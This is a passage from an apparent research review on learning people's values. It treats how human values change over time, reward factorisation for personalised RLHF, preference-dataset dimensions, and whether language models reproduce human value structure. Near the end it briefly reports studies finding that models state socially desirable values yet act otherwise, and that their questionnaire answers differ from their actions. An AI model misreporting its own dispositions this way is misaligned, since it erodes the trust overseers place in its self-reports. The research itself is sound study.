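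Bardi, Lee and colleagues distinguish changes in a group's average from changes in rank order in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*. Either can happen without the other. If half of a group came to care more about Security and the other half came to care less about it by the same amount, the average would stay the same even though everyone had changed.

People's value profiles tend to look more stable than they are, because most people put Benevolence near the top and Power near the bottom. Ines's ranking this year would probably correlate with a stranger's ranking from ten years ago. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The students' earlier and later profiles correlated at 0.66 on average, but at only 0.45 when the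 researchers compared just what was distinctive about each student. The lower figure is the relevant one for a learner, because the learner can start from the average ranking without knowing anything about the person.

### How closely repeated scores agree

The psychologist Kelly began following engaged couples in the 1930s and gave them Vernon and Allport's value scales again twenty years later. Their values had not stayed perfectly stable, according to Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021).

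The most useful modern data come from a Dutch panel analysed in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), in which 1,599 people answered questions about their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. The rank-order correlation averaged 0.53 between consecutive waves and was 0.44 between the first and last waves, 12 years apart. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation was therefore present at the first retest. The correlation was also nearly the same whether consecutive waves were one year apart (0.54) or three (0.53).

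Smallenbroek and Stanciu, in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel but included anyone aged 25 to 70 who had answered at least once, for a sample of 10,860. Differences between people made up 45% to 59% of the variance in each value, and the rest was variation within the same person over time. Steady individual trends explained only 1% to 2% of the total variance. Nearly all of the other within-person variation was fluctuation around a person's own trend, which includes measurement error, although Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe all within-person variation as change within individuals.

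Their estimates for Universalism imply that, among people of the same age, sex and generation, two scores correlate at 0.53 when taken a year apart and 0.44 when taken eleven years apart, much as Leijen and colleagues found. If we keep only each person's trend and remove the fluctuations around it, the correlation over eleven years is 0.80. Some of those fluctuations may be real changes that didn't last, but a learner trying to predict the distant future could still ignore them.

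Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed two German panels. One followed 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years. The other drew on a representative survey covering 26 years, although most of its 7,833 respondents took part for only part of that period. The representative survey asked about life goals, such as career success and having children, rather than using one of Schwartz's questionnaires. The researchers sorted these goals into Schwartz's four groups after comparing them with his portraits in a separate sample.

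The table compares these results with those of Bardi and colleagues and those of *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, in which Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues studied 270 people in their twenties.

| Study | People | Time between measurements | Rank-order correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bardi and colleagues | School and university students | 3 to 12 months | 0.48 to 0.76 |
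| Bardi and colleagues | 135 Australian adults | 2 years | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 465 adolescents | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | 270 young adults | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German peace activists | 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | German general population | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |
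| Leijen and colleagues | 1,599 Dutch people | 1 to 3 years | 0.53 (average) |
| Leijen and colleagues | The same people | 12 years | 0.44 (average) |

*Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed 3,962 people in New Zealand for three years and called their value priorities "highly stable". The exception was conservation values among women, which were most stable at age 50 and less so afterwards.

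These figures don't closely track the length of the interval, and some of the spread probably comes from differences between the questionnaires. The young adults answered Schwartz's portraits, while the Dutch panel used Rokeach's older list of values, which measured Stimulation and Power with only one item each. Stability also differed by age. Over the 12 years, the average correlation was 0.34 among the youngest Dutch generation, who were about 21 at the start, and 0.47 among the baby boomers. A learner should therefore discount aging evidence about a 21-year-old faster than evidence about a 54-year-old.

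### Growing older or being born earlier

In surveys, older people care less about Stimulation than younger people do. A learner should gradually lower the weight it gives to Stimulation as a young user gets older if ageing causes this difference, but not if people born earlier have always cared less about it.

Even with a long panel, researchers can't estimate separate effects of age, year of birth and current year without further assumptions, because any two of these determine the third. The two analyses of the Dutch panel show how much the results depend on those assumptions. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between older and younger people to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute them mostly to age. Leijen and colleagues also kept only people who had answered in all seven waves, about a quarter of those who started, and these people may be unusual.

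The analyses do agree on some of the changes within people. People valued stimulation less over time, and the decline was fastest among the young. In the model of Leijen and colleagues, the youngest generation's yearly change was 0.05 points lower than the oldest generation's, a gap of roughly two-thirds of a point over 12 years on a seven-point scale. Later generations valued hedonism more, but people did not lose interest in it as they aged, so a learner shouldn't expect a 30-year-old who values pleasure to value it less with age.

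Age differences in moral foundations are ambiguous in the same way. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (Zakharin and Bates) found that the oldest participants in American and British samples scored about 0.75 standard deviations higher than the youngest on the binding foundations. The study measured each person only once, so the difference could come from age, generation or both.

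Events can also temporarily change the values of a whole population. Bardi and colleagues describe research in which Security became more important after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to its earlier level. A learner that treated the rise as permanent would have been overestimating the importance of Security within a few years.

### Values change in the pattern of the circle

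The most useful finding for a learner is that changes in people's values form roughly the same circle as the values themselves. Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's earlier score on a value from the later one, then examined how these changes correlated across people. People whose Conformity rose tended to become more concerned with Security, its neighbour on the circle, and less concerned with Self-Direction, on the opposite side.

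Bardi and colleagues explain this through repeated conflict between values. Suppose an employee has come to care more about both Conformity and Self-Direction. Whenever a manager asks for something objectionable, the employee must choose between complying, which fits Conformity, and refusing, which fits Self-Direction. After enough of these situations, the employee is likely to resolve the conflict by caring less about one of the two values.

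The pattern appeared in four different groups: 811 adolescents over nine months, British students over a year, other British students over three months, and Australian adults over two years. The match was imperfect, since Universalism and Benevolence swapped places in three of the four studies, and over three months Stimulation changed more like Tradition than like Hedonism. Still, this is evidence about change within people, which correlations from a single survey can't provide.

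Centring could produce some of the pattern. Three of the studies used centred scores, whose changes must add up to zero, so a rise in one value must come with falls in others. Bardi and colleagues reply that the arithmetic doesn't require those falls to be on the opposite side of the circle. This defends the order of the values well, but it doesn't show how strong the opposition is. Their two main dimensions captured 33% to 36% of the variance in the changes. If ten centred scores changed independently, two dimensions would still capture 22% in a very large sample and roughly 30% in a sample of 120, about the size of the three smaller studies.

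Temporary moods are another possible explanation. Someone who feels adventurous on the day of the second survey may rate Stimulation and Self-Direction higher and Security lower, then go back to normal the next day. With only two measurements, researchers can't distinguish this from a lasting change. The study of 465 adolescents is better evidence because it estimated each student's trend over four measurements, and those trends also followed the circle.

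When a group's average values change, opposing values need not move in opposite directions. Among the same adolescents, Power–Dominance and Universalism–Nature both became more important on average, although they are opposing values. Smallenbroek and colleagues report that opposing values moved in opposite directions in the two German panels, but this is only partly true of the peace activists. Their average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 over 18 years, while openness to change dipped and then returned to its starting level.

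A learner could use the pattern by assuming that changes in the weights are correlated. If Ines's recent choices suggest that she cares more about Power than she used to, the learner should lower its estimate of her weight on Universalism, even if its evidence about Universalism is several years old. The adjustment should be small unless the correlation is strong.

### Who is likely to change

Bardi and colleagues asked the Australian adults which major events they had experienced in the two years between surveys, from changing schools to the death of a spouse. People who had experienced more of these events changed their values more (a correlation of 0.25). Older people changed less, but this correlation was weaker (−0.15) and only marginal once the researchers took life events into account. The events didn't predict which values would change, apart from Tradition, and even Tradition rose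 for some people and fell for others. After a divorce or a bereavement, a learner should therefore widen its uncertainty about a person's weights without shifting its estimates in any particular direction.

An unusual combination of values may be another warning sign. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 samples of children and adolescents, totalling 7,126 participants from seven cultural groups. It measured how coherent each child's ratings were, meaning how well they fitted either Schwartz's theoretical circle or the typical pattern in the child's own sample. Children with less coherent ratings later changed their values more, regardless of age. The link was stronger for the comparison with the child's own sample.

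Careless answers could produce much the same result. A child who ticks boxes at random will have an incoherent profile the first time and a very different one the next. Measurement error is a serious problem whenever researchers subtract one score from another. If scores have a reliability of 0.7 and correlate at 0.53 between occasions, real change accounts for only 36% of the variance in the differences. Daniel and colleagues used trends over three or more measurements when available, which should reduce the problem. A cautious learner could respond to an odd profile by asking more questions, which would be sensible whether the person was about to change or had answered carelessly.

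### What twin studies measure

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

Suppose a value correlates at 0.5 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. The estimated heritability is 40%. Growing up in the same family accounts for another 10%, which is the rest of the identical twins' correlation of 0.5. The remaining 50% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from measurement error. The estimate assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the value.

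Heritability describes how much genes account for differences between people in a value, not whether the value can change. A war could raise everyone's concern for Security by the same amount without changing its heritability. A heritability of 40% also does not mean that genes produced 40% of Ines's concern for Security.

### The dispute over moral foundations

Moral foundations theory holds that the foundations are partly innate, so people's scores should be fairly stable and partly heritable. Smith, Alford and colleagues tested this in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* by surveying Australian twins twice. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Study shakes foundation of morals’ role in political ideology*, Smith had set out to show that the foundations were heritable and stable. The team instead found that people's scores varied substantially over time, and it found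 little evidence that they were heritable. Changes in the foundations also did little to explain changes in political attitudes.

Haidt, one of the theory's founders, replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the first survey had barely measured the foundations. It used two items per foundation, and the theory's own researchers had dropped three of the ten items from their questionnaire. In a separate dataset of 28,596 people, these short scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full questionnaire. Political ideology, which looked much more stable, was measured with 23 items, so Haidt argued that comparing the stability of the two was unfair.

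A simple calculation supports the objection. The second survey used a 20-item version with an average reliability of 0.71 in Haidt's data. Even if nobody's foundations had changed, scores from the two surveys would correlate at only about 0.61 (√(0.53 × 0.71)). Measurement error also lowers estimates of heritability. On a scale with a reliability of 0.53, a foundation with a true heritability of 40% would appear to be only about 21% heritable.

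Smith and colleagues had reported better reliabilities in their own sample. Haidt attributed these to the question format, which leads some people to rate everything high and others to rate everything in the middle. His explanation only partly defends the moral foundations, because people who kept the same habit in the second survey would have looked more stable than they were.

In *Ideology Justifies Morality*, Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith, two of whom were on the original team, used three further panels from two countries to test whether poor measurement explained the earlier result. They found no support for that view. Political attitudes were again stable, and there was some evidence that they predicted later moral foundations better than the foundations predicted later politics. This makes it much harder to attribute the earlier result to the ten items in the first survey. It leaves open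 whether a better questionnaire, such as the one Atari and colleagues published later, in 2023, would show moral foundations to be more stable.

For now, a learner should rely less on old foundation scores than on old political attitudes. If Hatemi and colleagues are right about the direction of influence, someone who changes political allegiance may later answer questions about loyalty or authority differently, so the learner should not treat the earlier answers as fixed.

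Other twin studies have found more heritability. Zakharin and Bates (2022) reported two studies with 2,020 participants in total. The first showed significant heritability for two broad factors, individualizing and binding. PsyPost's *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* describes another study of Australian twins, on utilitarian leanings. Heritability was 58% for impartial concern for everyone's welfare and 42% for willingness to cause harm for a greater good. These leanings are neither basic values nor moral foundations, so the figures can't be applied to Schwartz's circle.

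In value learning, heritability is useful only for guessing a person's values from those of relatives, and even this use is limited. In the example with correlations of 0.5 and 0.3, learning the exact weight of Ines's identical twin would remove 25% of the uncertainty about Ines's weight, and learning an ordinary sibling's would remove about 9%. One observation of Ines herself, as noisy as assumed in the earlier example about Power, would remove 50%.

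### How fast to discount old evidence

Benevolence scores in the Dutch panel correlated at 0.57 between 2008 and 2009, so the 2008 scores leave 68% of the variance in the 2009 scores unexplained. A learner might conclude that its evidence about people goes badly out of date within a year.

But both scores contain error. Suppose each has a reliability of 0.7, close to the average for the panel's scales. The correlation between people's underlying weights is then

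0.57 / √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.81

which leaves only 34% of the variance open. Half of what looked like change was error. The result depends on the assumed reliability. The Benevolence scale's own figure was 0.78, which would give a correlation of 0.73 and leave 47% open.

The correction makes a large practical difference. With the noise assumed in the earlier example and a correlation of 0.81, knowing Ines's exact weight on Benevolence from a year ago would be worth about two fresh observations of her current weight. A learner that used 0.57 would treat it as worth only half an observation. It would also count the same noise twice, because the logistic model already allows for noisy choices when the learner estimates the old weight.

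Applying the first year's loss every year would also overstate the decline in the correlation. A correlation multiplied by 0.81 each year would be 0.08 after 12 years, but the observed 12-year correlation for Benevolence was 0.45, or about 0.65 after correction.

| Age of the evidence | Correlation with today's weight | Variance left open | Worth in fresh observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.81 | 34% | 2.0 |
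| 12 years, from the Dutch data | 0.65 | 58% | 0.7 |
| 12 years, repeating the first year's loss | 0.08 | 99% | 0.01 |

After the first year, the correlation fell by only about 2% a year. A single discount rate can't reproduce both the early drop and the slow decline. A learner could instead split each weight into a lasting level, which drifts slowly, and a temporary deviation, which fades within a year or so. Recent choices would inform both parts, and old choices only the lasting level.

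Some of the early drop may be measurement error. The reliability of 0.7 measures how well the items agree within one survey, so it doesn't capture error from a mood that affects all of someone's answers that day. If reliability were 0.6 once such moods were counted as error, the corrected correlations would be 0.95 after one year and 0.75 after twelve, and old evidence would be even more informative.

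All of these rates come from questionnaires. Value weights inferred from choices could change faster. After a pay rise, for instance, an extra €100 might matter less to Ines even though she would rate her values the same as before. A developer could estimate the rate directly by giving some users the same choices again after a month, a year and several years. The one-month retest would show how much of the disagreement between answers was noise, and the later retests would show how quickly the weights changed.

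## Dimensions found in the preference data used to train AI

For RLHF, developers already collect people's choices between AI answers on a large scale. Researchers can look for dimensions in these choices without any psychological theory, much as economists looked for components behind choices between lotteries. The dimensions they find help predict which answer a person will pick. But most concern how an answer is written, and which ones researchers find depends heavily on the prompts and answers people saw.

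### A personal mix of shared rewards

Developers usually fit one reward function to everyone's comparisons. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of the problem with this. If 51% of people prefer one answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the other, a system that always gives the more popular answer disappoints 49% of its users. Xing showed that people can split evenly between two options because they fail to notice a difference between them. An even split can also occur when two groups have strong and opposite preferences.

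Reward factorisation gives each person a reward function of their own, built from a few shared ones:

reward(person, answer) = w₁ × φ₁(answer) + w₂ × φ₂(answer) + … + w_K × φ_K(answer)

Each φ is a shared function that scores any answer to a prompt, and the weights w belong to the person. This is the weighted sum from the example of the two job offers, except that the features are no longer given in advance. The method goes like this:

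1. Collect comparisons, and record (anonymously) who made each one.
2. Use a language model to turn every prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text.
3. Adjust the shared functions and everyone's weights together, until the logistic formula makes the observed choices as probable as possible.
4. Freeze the shared functions.
5. Ask a new person for a few comparisons, and fit only that person's weights.

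The last step is ordinary logistic regression, which is easy to solve. Step 3 is harder because the functions and the weights multiply each other, so the program can get stuck in a poor solution.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, used embeddings of 4,096 numbers and made each shared function a weighted sum of them. A separate reward function for each of 643 people would need 643 × 4,096 parameters, or about 2.6 million. With ten shared functions, the total is 10 × 4,096 for the functions and 10 × 643 for the people, or about 47,000, which is 98% fewer. A new person adds only ten weights instead of 4,096. (Ten is for illustration, since Bose and colleagues chose the number for each dataset from a range of 2 to 50.)

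### How much personal weights help

The table shows how often Bose and colleagues' method correctly predicted new people's choices, compared with a single shared reward. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Dataset | Comparisons from each new person | Shared reward | Personal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM: conversations with 21 language models | About 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts, 100 comparisons from each training rater | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
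| The same, 150 comparisons from each training rater | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Simulated users with very different tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Simulated users with more similar tastes | 9 | 93.1% | 96.1% |

Personal weights outperform the shared reward in every row, but their advantage on the Reddit summaries shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each training rater supplied 50 more comparisons. A shortage of data apparently caused part of the gap. These rows also include only 40 raters, half of them used for training.

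The result on PRISM is the most impressive, because the participants were real people from 75 countries. The gain is also surprisingly large for about four comparisons per person. However, PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so different people hardly ever judged the same pair of answers. Suppose Ines asks only for recipes, for which nearly everyone likes lists, and her neighbour asks only about bereavement, for which nearly everyone likes prose. A learner could wrongly assign them different tastes, and this would help it predict their other choices as long as they kept to their usual subjects. Bose and colleagues tested their predictions for each person on further conversations from the same dataset, which wouldn't expose this mistake. A reward function can take account of the prompt, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

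Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, regard the learning problem as ill-posed when people don't judge the same pairs. They therefore added simulated judgements to PRISM, using language models to play the participants, and ran most of their other experiments on simulated users too. In their one test on real people, 28 volunteers each made 15 comparisons, from which the system learned their weights, and then 15 more between a default GPT-4o answer and a version tailored to them. They preferred the tailored version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). However, the volunteers didn't see answers tailored to somebody else, so some of the improvements may have appealed to everyone.

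Choosing the questions well also reduces how many are needed. Shenfeld and colleagues had each simulated user compare the pairs of answers for which the system's prediction was most uncertain, and 15 of these comparisons were as informative as more than 40 comparisons of random pairs.

Barreto and colleagues used simulated raters so that they could control exactly how much the raters disagreed. They defined 13 features of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each rater either liked or disliked each feature. After ten comparisons from a new rater, the factorised model predicted about 70% of that rater's choices. Two language models given the same ten examples in their prompts did no better than chance, though these were 2024 models and current ones may well do better.

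Barreto and colleagues also tested a variant in which they first trained a reward model on everyone's choices without recording who made them, then adjusted its final layer to each new rater. The adjusted model did no better than the unadjusted one. If half the raters like long answers and half dislike them, training a shared reward model on their choices doesn't push it to represent length, and adjusting the final layer later can't make use of a missing feature. Developers who discard their raters' identities may therefore lose information that they can't recover.

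The number of raters also matters. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error across the population. With a fixed set of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total of comparisons, it is lowest when every comparison comes from a different person. A learner that estimates separate weights for each rater needs several comparisons from each, but it should still generally learn more about a population from a thousand people answering ten questions each than from ten people answering a thousand each.

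### Why learned weights don't reveal tradeoffs

The number of shared functions that predicts best can differ from the number of dimensions in people's preferences. The best number depends on how much data there is, because every extra function adds a weight to estimate. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions on their version of PRISM, when they had 40 answers from each new person. The best number can also exceed the true number. Barreto and colleagues' model was most robust with 32 or more learned features, even though 13 features had produced all the choices.

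The functions themselves are partly arbitrary, as Shenfeld and colleagues point out. Suppose one function scores detail and the other scores warmth, and Ines has a weight of 2 on detail and 1 on warmth. A learner could replace them with "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth", and give her weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Her reward for every answer would be exactly the same:

1.5 × (detail + warmth) + 0.5 × (detail − warmth) = 2 × detail + 1 × warmth

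No amount of data on her choices can favour one description over the other, but the correlations between weights depend on which description is used. If people's weights on detail and warmth are uncorrelated, with variances of 3 and 1, the weights on the two replacement functions correlate at 0.5. Reversing the second function to "warmth minus detail" changes the correlation to −0.5. A negative correlation between two learned weights is therefore evidence that people trade one thing off against another only if there is an independent reason to prefer those two functions. Psychologists have the same freedom when they rotate components, but they at least know the wording of their questionnaire items.

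Bose and colleagues reduce this freedom by requiring each person's weights to be positive and add up to 1. Like centring, this constraint itself creates negative correlations. If the weights on the six functions had equal variance, they would correlate at −0.2 on average, whatever people wanted.

None of this harms predictions, and a learner can still use the correlations in its prior as long as it keeps the same functions. Current methods make little use of these correlations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and as a single point, without any measure of uncertainty. The second criticism is a bit unfair to Shenfeld and colleagues, who use uncertainty to pick their questions, but the first seems right. Their method pulls each new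 person's weights towards zero, which amounts to a prior in which the weights are unrelated, so learning that Ines likes detail does not change its estimate of how much she likes warmth.

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) applies principal component analysis to the embeddings of preferred and rejected answers, and treats each component as a reward function that can then be weighted using a small set of comparisons. The method needs no record of who made each choice. But without that record, the components can only describe how answers differ, and people do not necessarily disagree about a large difference between answers. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes these components as interpretable, but later evidence gives some reason to doubt this.

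### What the dimensions are about

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) set out to name the dimensions in seven widely used preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that had to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. A language model described what pairs with high values of a feature had in common, such as "uses emojis". A second model labelled new pairs using only that description, and the researchers dropped any feature whose values didn't correlate with the labels. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed, compared with about five when they used principal components instead.

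Movva and colleagues then tested which features predicted people's choices, after controlling for length. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the features scored 0.672 on average, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model, which people cannot interpret. A few nameable features therefore achieve about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which uses the same approach on six datasets, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the signal.

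The researchers list every feature but don't say how many concern style and how many concern values, so only a rough count is possible. The table puts a feature under values if it concerns something a person might care about in life, such as tradition or sustainability, and under style if it concerns how the answer is presented or how definite it is.

| Dataset | Named features | Values | Style | Subject matter |
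|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | 31 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| PRISM | 23 | 0 | 20 | 3 |

Several of these are judgement calls, and another reader might classify three or four of them differently. In the other five datasets, about ten of the 106 features concern harmful or sexual requests and whether the model refuses them. Most of the rest are about style.

Both Community Alignment and PRISM told participants to start conversations about values, so the contrast between their results probably comes from the answers participants were shown. PRISM's answers came from 21 models responding independently, and they varied mainly in tone and in willingness to take a position. For Community Alignment, the researchers prompted one model to write four answers with "diverse values". People can't express a preference for tradition when the answers don't differ on it, so the lack of value dimensions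 in PRISM doesn't show how much its participants cared about tradition.

Some of the value features in Community Alignment look a lot like Schwartz's values. The feature for traditional choices that respect authority resembles Tradition, the one for luxury and exclusivity resembles Power, the one for places off the beaten path resembles Stimulation, and the one for sustainability resembles the part of Universalism that concerns nature. These similarities are only mildly encouraging. Although the algorithm that produced the features had no access to the theory, the prompt used to generate the answers asked for different values, and the model that wrote them was presumably trained on plenty of psychology.

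The weights on such features can be misleading. Mentioning sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points, although three-quarters of the participants placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and concluded that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what people had asked. For example, one user wanted outfit ideas for a formal event, and one answer recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. A learner that took the weight at face value would infer that these people dislike sustainability, and might recommend against sustainable options when they asked how to insulate a house.

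Preferences also reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena, but hurt it in a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, while complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points in the Anthropic data. A developer who pools these datasets will get average preferences that match neither group of raters.

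Participants in the Community Alignment dataset disagreed most about format. They generally disliked prose where a list would do, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred prose. The spread in participants' weights on this feature was nearly twice as large as on any other. Mentions of sustainability were among the next most divisive features, and their weight varied with participants' politics. If the weights are normally distributed, the published mean and spread imply that about 10% of participants favoured answers that mentioned sustainability.

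Since the features have names, a developer can decide which to personalise. Movva and colleagues adjusted only the weight on prose and left political features alone, so that the system wouldn't simply tell people what they already believed. This fairly safe change improved predictions slightly, by up to 1.1 points after 16 conversations with a person.

### People see different values in the same text

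A designer could avoid unnamed dimensions by scoring every option on Schwartz's values and learning only the weights. This assumes that people agree on which values an option expresses. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on social media in *Whose Values?*. They collected 5,211 posts from the feeds of American users of X, and 1,079 people each rated 30 of them for the nineteen narrower values. The raters had first completed a short training exercise and passed a test.

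Agreement among the raters was low. For each post, the researchers ranked the nineteen values by how strongly each person saw them expressed, and two people's rankings correlated at only 0.20 on average. In a post saying that not all disabilities are visible, all the raters saw concern for others and none saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility. The 0.20 somewhat understates agreement, because most ratings were zero, so small differences changed the rankings a lot. The calculation also left out cases where two people agreed that a post expressed no values.

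| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without further training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The same, adjusted to the individual reader | 0.334 |

To adjust the predictions, Epstein and colleagues asked each person 25 more questions about particular posts and values. They had chosen these questions by having 51 other people rate the same 30 posts and finding the principal components of their disagreements. The first 25 components explained 86% of the disagreement, but 25 is half of all the components that 51 people's ratings can have. So the disagreements don't reduce to a few dimensions the way Chapman and colleagues' economic tasks did.

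Most of the improvement from 0.201 to 0.334 came from predicting what people agree on, and less than a third came from modelling the reader. A model can also agree with a person more easily than a second person can, because the second person's ratings add their own random error.

Readers disagreed partly because of their own values. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement, stimulation and both kinds of security, people who held the value more strongly were more likely to see it in a post. A learner that treats the scores as fixed would miss this. Suppose an assistant scores a charity job highly on Universalism and suggests it to Ines, who turns it down. She may care little about Universalism, or she may care a great deal and doubt that this charity does any good. As with Miriam's vaccination, the choice alone doesn't show whether the reason is her values or her beliefs, so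 the assistant should ask her what she thinks of the charity.

### Learned features against Schwartz's values

A learner restricted to Schwartz's values would do badly on the data in this section because it would have no feature for whether an answer used lists or prose, which made the largest difference to people's choices in Community Alignment. It might also draw false conclusions about values. For example, if people preferred lists and answers that mentioned spirituality were usually in prose, it would infer that people disliked spirituality.

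Learned features have the opposite weakness. They fit the choices they were learned from, but an assistant can't use a weight on bullet points to work out which job Ines should take. Schwartz's values are supposed to apply in any situation, so a weight on Security learned from her choice of pension might be relevant to her choice of job. How relevant is uncertain, because ratings of values predict most behaviour only weakly.

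Barreto and colleagues note that it should be easy to add hand-made features to learned ones. The hand-made features could include scores for the nineteen values. The data would then determine how much each feature counted, and the learned features could account for effects of style that would otherwise distort the weights on values.

None of these studies compares psychological dimensions with learned ones on held-out choices. For that comparison, many people would need to judge the same pairs of answers, and the answers would need to vary in both style and values. Researchers could then fit one model with scores for the nineteen values, another with nineteen learned features, and a third with both, and include the length and format of each answer in all three. They should test the models on new people and new kinds of prompt. Learned features would almost certainly predict better on familiar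 prompts, where they can reflect habits shared by the prompts and raters. The value scores would have their best chance of predicting better when the subject changed, for example from recipes to careers.

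## Whether language models reproduce the human structure of values

If language models have learned from text which values tend to go together in people, a value learner could take its prior from a model instead of from surveys.

A language model could show the human structure of values in its own behaviour, so that training it towards Power moved it away from Universalism. Even without values of its own, a model could represent that people who care about Power tend to care less about Universalism. A value learner needs only this knowledge about people. Most of the research concerns models' own answers, actions or internal states, so it bears on value learning only indirectly.

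### Giving human questionnaires to models

The easiest test is to give models the questionnaires that psychologists give to people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) did this with 50 models and 45 questionnaires. A single principal component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models. If all 45 scores contributed to it equally, any two would correlate at about 0.46 in absolute value, whatever they were supposed to measure. Much of the difference between two models' scores on a tradition scale may therefore reflect this shared component rather than anything specific to tradition.

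*AI Psychometrics* (2026) is more favourable. Answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 met most of the usual standards for validity, and only LLaMA-2 failed on convergent validity. The newer model in each family did better than the older one. But a model could produce convincing answers by reproducing how people fill in questionnaires, which wouldn't show that the answers describe the model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that validity also includes ecological validity, or whether results carry over to real-world settings.

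Some studies build part of the structure into the scoring. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asked 106 models questions from the World Values Survey and converted the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Annotators could assign a question to several values. If the same question raises the scores for both Tradition and Conformity, those scores will correlate across models even if the answers to different questions are unrelated. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) instead has people and models sort the same statements by priority. This makes the comparison fairer, but a forced ranking removes information about how important each respondent considers the statements on average, much as centring does.

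Models' answers also depend on the details of the question. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, Lee (2026) had eight models choose between pairs of Schwartz's values in fields such as medicine and defence. For each pair, a model wrote its own dilemma and picked a side, then did this four more times with a new story each time. All five choices agreed in only 57% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When Lee repeated identical prompts three to four weeks later, 92% to 99% of the choices were the same, so random variation explains little of the inconsistency.

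The 57% figure is compatible with fairly consistent choices. A model that made its usual choice 89% of the time would make the same choice five times in a row in about 57% of cases. And since the stories differed, a different choice was sometimes reasonable. Choices also depended heavily on the field. Grok 4.1 Fast chose Power in 43% of its comparisons overall but in 66% of those about defence, while the figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 were 5% and 12%. A single set of value weights for a model would miss these shifts.

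### When answers and actions differ

A bigger problem for questionnaires is that models can act differently from how they answer. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) built 4,335 tasks in which an AI agent uses software tools and must favour one of two conflicting values. For four models, they compared the agents' actions with the models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the tasks. The actions and answers showed very different value priorities. The software through which a model used its tools also changed the results.

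People almost everywhere rank Benevolence first, but its rank in language models can depend heavily on the method. In Lee's forced choices, seven of the eight models ranked it third out of ten. In the agent tasks, which covered 14 mostly different models, it tended to rank near the bottom. The low rank there may be because Benevolence means caring for the people close to you, and an agent managing someone's database has no friends or family in the task.

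*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) studies a similar gap, in which models can state socially desirable values and then fail to follow them in the advice they write. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compares models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities they assign to different responses, which it uses as a stand-in for behaviour. It also examines whether questionnaires are too transparent. When an item asks about helping others, the answer that sounds good is obvious, and a model trained to sound helpful may give that answer whatever it would do in practice.

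Value ratings predict behaviour only weakly in people as well as in models. For people, psychologists have decades of evidence about which ratings predict which acts, but developers can't assume that any of it applies to models.

### Looking for the circle inside a model

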